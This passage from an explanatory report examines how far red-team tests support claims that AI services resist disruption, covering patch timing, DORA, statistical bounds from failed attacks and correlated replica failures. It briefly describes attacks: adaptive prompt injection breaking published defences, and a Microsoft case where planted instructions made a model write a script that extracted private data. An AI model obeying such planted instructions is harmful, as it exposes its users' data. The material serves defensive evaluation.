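A chance of 0.13% is about one in 750. If attackers are already using the flaw against similar organisations, the real chance is probably much higher, so patching immediately is better despite the greater risk of an outage. If the flaw is on a machine that outsiders can't reach, testing the patch for a week may be worthwhile.

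The calculation counts only downtime, but an attacker may also steal data. An organisation that restores its service from backups still can't make stolen medical records secret again. If it considers the theft as bad as another 500 hours of downtime, waiting is better only when *q* is below about 0.017%, or one in 6,000.

How long a company can test a fix also depends on who else knows about the flaw. When a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed, and AI can help them do it faster. A flaw found by a company's own red team may still be secret, which gives the company more time to test. That advantage shrinks as AI makes attackers more likely to find the same flaw independently.

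Undoing a bad patch quickly changes the answer even more. If engineers could reverse the patch in one hour instead of 24, the expected loss from patching now would fall to 0.005 hours, and waiting would be better only if *q* were below about 0.006%. Meeting Microsoft's one-hour recovery target would therefore make fast patching safer, provided its engineers could quickly identify the faulty patch. In November, that took them many hours.

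Organisations can also install a patch on a tenth of their servers first and watch for trouble. If a fault appears quickly and harms only the users of those servers, the expected loss per user falls from 0.12 hours to 0.012. They can then move on to the remaining servers within hours instead of waiting a week. But gradual installation doesn't help with a fault that stays hidden for months, like the one in Microsoft's July update. A week of extra testing probably wouldn't have caught that fault either, unless Microsoft had also changed the tests.

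Finally, the calculation covers only one organisation. If thousands of organisations install the same faulty patch on the same day, the result is a common-cause failure, and a hospital could lose its email, payroll and suppliers at once. Staggering installation across organisations would reduce that risk but leave some of them exposed to attack for longer.

### Required tests and audits

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has made much of the repair cycle a legal duty for banks, insurers and other financial firms. All but the smallest firms must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year, rank and repair the problems they find, and have a method for confirming that each problem is fully resolved.

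Firms that regulators select must also undergo threat-led penetration tests, normally at least every three years. These are closer to red-team exercises than to ordinary penetration tests, because the testers imitate real attackers and target live systems, in an active phase that lasts at least twelve weeks. Afterwards the firm gives the regulator a summary of the findings and a plan for the repairs. The public doesn't see the plan. Microsoft's published accounts of its own red team don't show that anyone outside the company receives such a plan.

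The Act also requires firms to control the risk that a test will disrupt their services, so the testers will presumably stop short of causing an outage, as Microsoft's red team does. The three years between tests are also long enough for a firm that installs 200 patches a year to make 600 changes.

DORA covers availability and can cover AI services, though it doesn't single them out. If a bank relies on a language model for a critical function, the model is part of the technology that the bank must manage and test, and the provider may have to take part in a threat-led test. If such a test could harm the provider's other customers, DORA allows several financial firms to arrange a joint test. European regulators also directly supervise the most important technology suppliers. Their first list of these suppliers, from November 2025, included Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business but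 not OpenAI or Anthropic. A hospital or school that uses the same model benefits from these rules only indirectly.

The American commitment is newer and much less specific. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft is not among the signatories. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. In December, the White House announced that the six companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

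Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors' stated job is to "monitor model safety". That wouldn't ordinarily include checking whether a service stays up. The companies have also set dates in January for control standards, which could cover availability by requiring, for example, recovery drills or a record of unrepaired red-team findings. Without such a standard, an auditor could approve a model's behaviour and never ask how long customers would lose access to it after an attack.

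Loss of quality is harder to classify under either arrangement. DORA requires firms to protect the integrity and availability of their data, but a model that gives worse answers, as Claude did in 2025, may leave every record intact. A bank could meet its targets for uptime and data protection while the model it uses gives staff bad advice. To detect that, the bank would have to test the model's answers before and after every update.

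## How far a test result supports a claim of resilience

A successful attack proves that a system had a weakness, at least under the conditions of the test, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence of resilience because another attempt might have worked. Microsoft's 2020 exercise is therefore good evidence that one Azure model was open to evasion that year. If the team had failed, the result would have been almost no evidence that the model was resilient, because the public record of the exercise is so short.

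A single success is weak evidence of how often an attack works. One success in 60 attempts is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.04% to 9%.

### What 60 failed attacks show

Suppose a red team attacks a service 60 times and fails every time. If each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. Statisticians usually summarise such a result with a 95% upper bound, which is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

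(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer (3/60 = 5%). The 60 failures are therefore good evidence against a success rate above about 5% per attempt, but not against a lower rate. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 failed attempts, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

| True chance of success per attempt | Chance that 60 attempts all fail | Chance that 10,000 attempts all fail |
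| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.2% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 55% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 94% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.4% | 37% |

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the red team will probably find nothing, but an attacker who tries 10,000 times will almost certainly succeed. A program making one attempt a minute would make that many in about a week.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a test in which every attack fails should change a manager's estimate of the attack success rate. Suppose the manager thinks it equally likely that attacks succeed at some worrying rate or at half that rate. If the worrying rate is 10%, 60 failed attacks with no successes reduce its probability from 50% to 4%. If it is 0.1%, they reduce its probability only to 49%. The amount of testing needed also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If wrongly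 approving the system would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, Kaur's method requires 915 attempts without a success for a worrying rate of 1%, and 9,204 for 0.1%.

Uptime has a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time *t* is then:

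*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After one month without failure, the program has an even chance of running another month without failure and about an 8% chance of running another year. These estimates assume that conditions stay the same. The defective update behind Microsoft's November 2026 outage ran for more than three months before the conditions that triggered the outage coincided.

### Attackers who learn

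These calculations assume that attempts are independent and resemble the attacks the service will face. A capable attacker breaks the first assumption by learning from each failure. Suppose the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failure multiplies the next attempt's chance by 1.05. The attacker then has a 93% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, compared with 10% for someone who learns nothing.

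According to Kaur, an expert who sends a hundred probes, using each result to choose the next, has run one trial, not a hundred. To claim the 5% bound, a company would need 60 separate campaigns that each start from scratch, without sharing notes. Attempts based on the same template are not fully independent either. If 60 attempts come in groups of ten with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much evidence as 32 independent attempts, and the bound rises to roughly 9%.

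Fixed lists of attacks don't meet the other assumption, because real attackers can adapt their attacks to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences for language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had found success rates near zero. On one small model, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. Neither set of experiments tried to cause an outage, but overload defences can have the same weakness. In the tests by Miao and colleagues, blocking internet addresses worked only until the attacker changed address.

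Adaptive campaigns cost more than fixed tests, but a single one can provide strong evidence. Kaur describes a campaign that would break 90% of weak systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a system, the odds that the system is weak fall ninefold. The same reduction would take about 4,400 fixed prompts if the worrying rate were 0.1%. But if the campaign would also break 85% of acceptable systems, its failure lowers the odds by only a third. An informative campaign must therefore be likely to fail against acceptable systems as well as likely to break weak ones.

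### Forecasting rare failures

A developer can't send a model as many test requests as its users will. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic and its collaborators, Jones, Tong and colleagues try to predict what a much larger number of requests would reveal. They estimate the probability that each request would produce a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it did. To make this prediction, they fit a line to the transformed probabilities of the ten riskiest requests and extend it.

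The method relies on a pattern. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the negative logarithm of the highest probability of a bad answer shrinks by about the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 0.1% chance of producing a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1% chance. The negative natural logarithm has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a chance of about 4.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 13%. A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 queries once might well have seen no bad answers.

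When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are useful for spotting a danger, but with a forecast of 5%, the true risk could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%. In their main misuse experiments, the method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

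The experiments covered dangerous chemical and biological instructions and power-seeking choices, not service disruption. They also assumed that attackers don't adapt and that later queries come from the same mix as the test. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Under the same assumptions and at that scale, a developer could plausibly use the method to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a day's traffic is to produce an extremely long answer. The method would be much less suitable for forecasting a cascading failure, which depends on the total load and the state of the servers rather than on any one query.

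### When copies fail together

Companies often support a claim of resilience by pointing to duplicate systems. Suppose each of two replicas is down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down 0.01% of the time. Engineers can allow for shared causes with the beta factor model, which Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, adapt for software in nuclear plants. It assigns a fraction β of each replica's failures to causes that disable both. If a tenth of failures are shared (β = 0.1), the replicas are down together for:

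0.1 × 1% + (0.9 × 1%)² = 0.1% + 0.0081% ≈ 0.11%

That is about 11 times the figure for independent failures, and the shared causes account for 93% of it. A third replica with the same shared causes would reduce the total only to 0.10%, so the money would be better spent on removing those causes.

A tenth may be optimistic for software, because identical copies contain identical bugs. Shorthill and colleagues allow β values up to 0.999 for software, compared with 0.3 in the hardware version of their method. At 0.999, a second copy gives almost no protection against software faults.

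Writing the two versions separately helps, but their failures still tend to coincide because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, an input that is difficult for one version is probably difficult for the other. Suppose 10% of requests are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on none of the easy ones. Each version then fails on 1% of all requests. Even if neither team copied the other's mistakes, both versions would fail on 0.1% of requests, ten times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

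Switching off one replica can't show how a service handles failures that affect all its replicas. For AI services, *DICOMPUTE* (2026) recommends testing the loss of a single worker separately from failures of the shared coordinator, network routing or login system, and from software defects that affect every copy. Testers should measure how many requests the service completes within its target time, since a server can stay online without doing useful work. An attacker can also target what the replicas share, so a β estimated from past accidents may be far too low for an attack.

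### Other limits and the cost of reducing them

A test result applies only to the parts of a system that the team attacked. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a Microsoft investigation in which an AI video-processing application was vulnerable because it contained an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video program. Testing the model alone would have missed the flaw. They advise starting with the harm that would matter and working backwards. For disruption, that means following a customer's task through every service it needs, which requires permission from more owners and means testers could accidentally break more things.

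Tests can also be unrealistic. Kaur found that the prompts in two standard safety tests resembled one another about three times as much as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so real attacks may be closer to the test prompts. For a load test, engineers can replay recorded traffic on the newest hardware, but the machines are expensive and the recordings may contain private data. Simulation is cheaper, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that once tests can be run in huge numbers, the main doubt becomes whether the test software itself is correct.

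Extra testing time brings diminishing returns because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper includes figures from engineers testing a military-style command and control system and repairing its faults. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Giving a red team credentials or source code at the start can save weeks, but the exercise then doesn't test how hard those are to obtain.

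The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that red-team results can depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions and tools it has, and how many rounds of attacks it runs. A company can check a team's skill with a positive control, in which the team attacks a copy of the system that has a known weakness. If the team usually finds the weakness, its failure against the real system is stronger evidence that the system is resilient. Building the copy takes work, though, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one.

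Systems also change after a test. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness had improved in some respects and worsened in others between model versions, so a result for one version can't be assumed to hold for the next. If each change to a service has a 0.1% chance of introducing a serious weakness, 200 changes have an 18% chance of introducing at least one. Engineers can repeat automated tests after every change and save full red-team campaigns for major ones. Repeating the tests uses computing time and delays releases, and they will still miss attacks that nobody has added to them.

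Finally, companies choose what to publish. Suppose a weak system has a 20% chance of passing any one exercise. If its owner runs ten independent exercises, there is an 89% chance that at least one produces a clean result. Registering each exercise in advance, with its goals and criteria for success, would make failures harder to hide. The company would have to admit embarrassing failures, though it might need to delay the details until it had made repairs. Outside testers would help too, but *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) observes that few people have put public third-party red-teaming into practice, despite broad support for it.

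### The charge of false assurance

The best argument for red-teaming is that people can combine faults that look minor on separate checklists. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how the Microsoft team used prompts in a less common language to discover an application's internal functions. The team then planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. A checklist could include each technique without anyone realising that the output of one would make the next possible. Unlike a list of settings, live exercises also give defenders practice at detecting an intruder and coordinating a response.

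Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, accept that red-teaming can be valuable but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". *Security practices in AI development* (2025) adds that developers can adjust the threats they test to suit their own preferences, then cite the exercise whenever anyone raises a concern. Outsiders often know too little about the tests to challenge them. Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming "performative" unless someone tracks the findings, fixes the flaws and checks that the fixes haven't caused new problems.

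Attack success rates can look more precise than they are. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Microsoft Research, argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons use rates that measure different things. For example, an attack that works 2% of the time has a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 tries, so one report could give a success rate of 2% and another 64% for the same attack on the same system. A fair comparison needs the same definition of success, range of attacks and rules for counting attempts.

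Bullwinkel and colleagues, writing about Microsoft's red team, say that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete" and that the aim is to make attacks cost more than they are worth. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair. A company can benefit from this even if testers keep finding flaws. But a customer deciding whether a hospital can rely on the service needs to know how much the cost of an attack has risen, which a list of repaired flaws doesn't show.

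Kaur defends testing by arguing that a clean result can be strong evidence for a suitably modest claim. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to misbehave on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. If it then handles 520 independent prompts without misbehaving, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. This supports a claim about common failures, but not one about rare disasters, and only if the test prompts are representative.

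The critics are therefore right about many public claims, but their objections are much weaker against red-teaming as a way to find and repair faults. To support a claim of resilience, it is sensible to combine a red-team result with load tests, recovery drills, operating history and an analysis of shared components. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) calls this kind of combined argument a "dependability case". It suggests that reviewing the case should cost at most a tenth as much as building it, so that outsiders can realistically check it. However, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a good development record followed by a long test without failures justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

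### What a report has to include

A report that claims resilience to disruption needs to include the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials, along with several other details. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading AI models, Kaur found only one result reported with both numbers.

| Detail | Why a reader needs it |
| --- | --- |
| The exact claim, including the attackers and kinds of disruption it covers | A service that withstands floods of traffic may still fail if someone steals an administrator's account |
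| The version, settings and date of the test, and major changes since | The result may no longer apply |
| The team's access, tools and time, and what was off limits | An untested route is not a safe one |
| What counted as an attempt and as a success, with the number of each | Without these, nobody can calculate an upper bound |
| Whether attempts shared people, templates or lessons | Related attempts provide less evidence than independent ones |
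| How often the team finds a known weakness | A team that usually misses it provides little reassurance |
| What the replicas share, and whether the team disabled it | Shared parts can cause most of the total failures |
| The share of requests answered correctly and on time during the disruption | A server can be online but useless |
| Times to detection and recovery, the recovery time objective, and whether staff had warning | Prepared staff may respond faster than they would in a real attack |
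| Which findings the company has repaired and retested, and which remain | Finding a flaw doesn't remove it |
| How many similar exercises the company ran, and who chose which to publish | One clean result may be the best of ten |

With these details, a company could make a claim such as: "In 60 independent campaigns against the March version, no team interrupted more than 1% of requests, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that a campaign succeeds is about 5%." This is less impressive than "our service is resilient", but a reader can check it and decide whether 5% is low enough. Most of the details wouldn't help an attacker. If one would, such as the name of a component that every replica depends on, the company could show it to an independent reviewer and publish the reviewer's conclusion.
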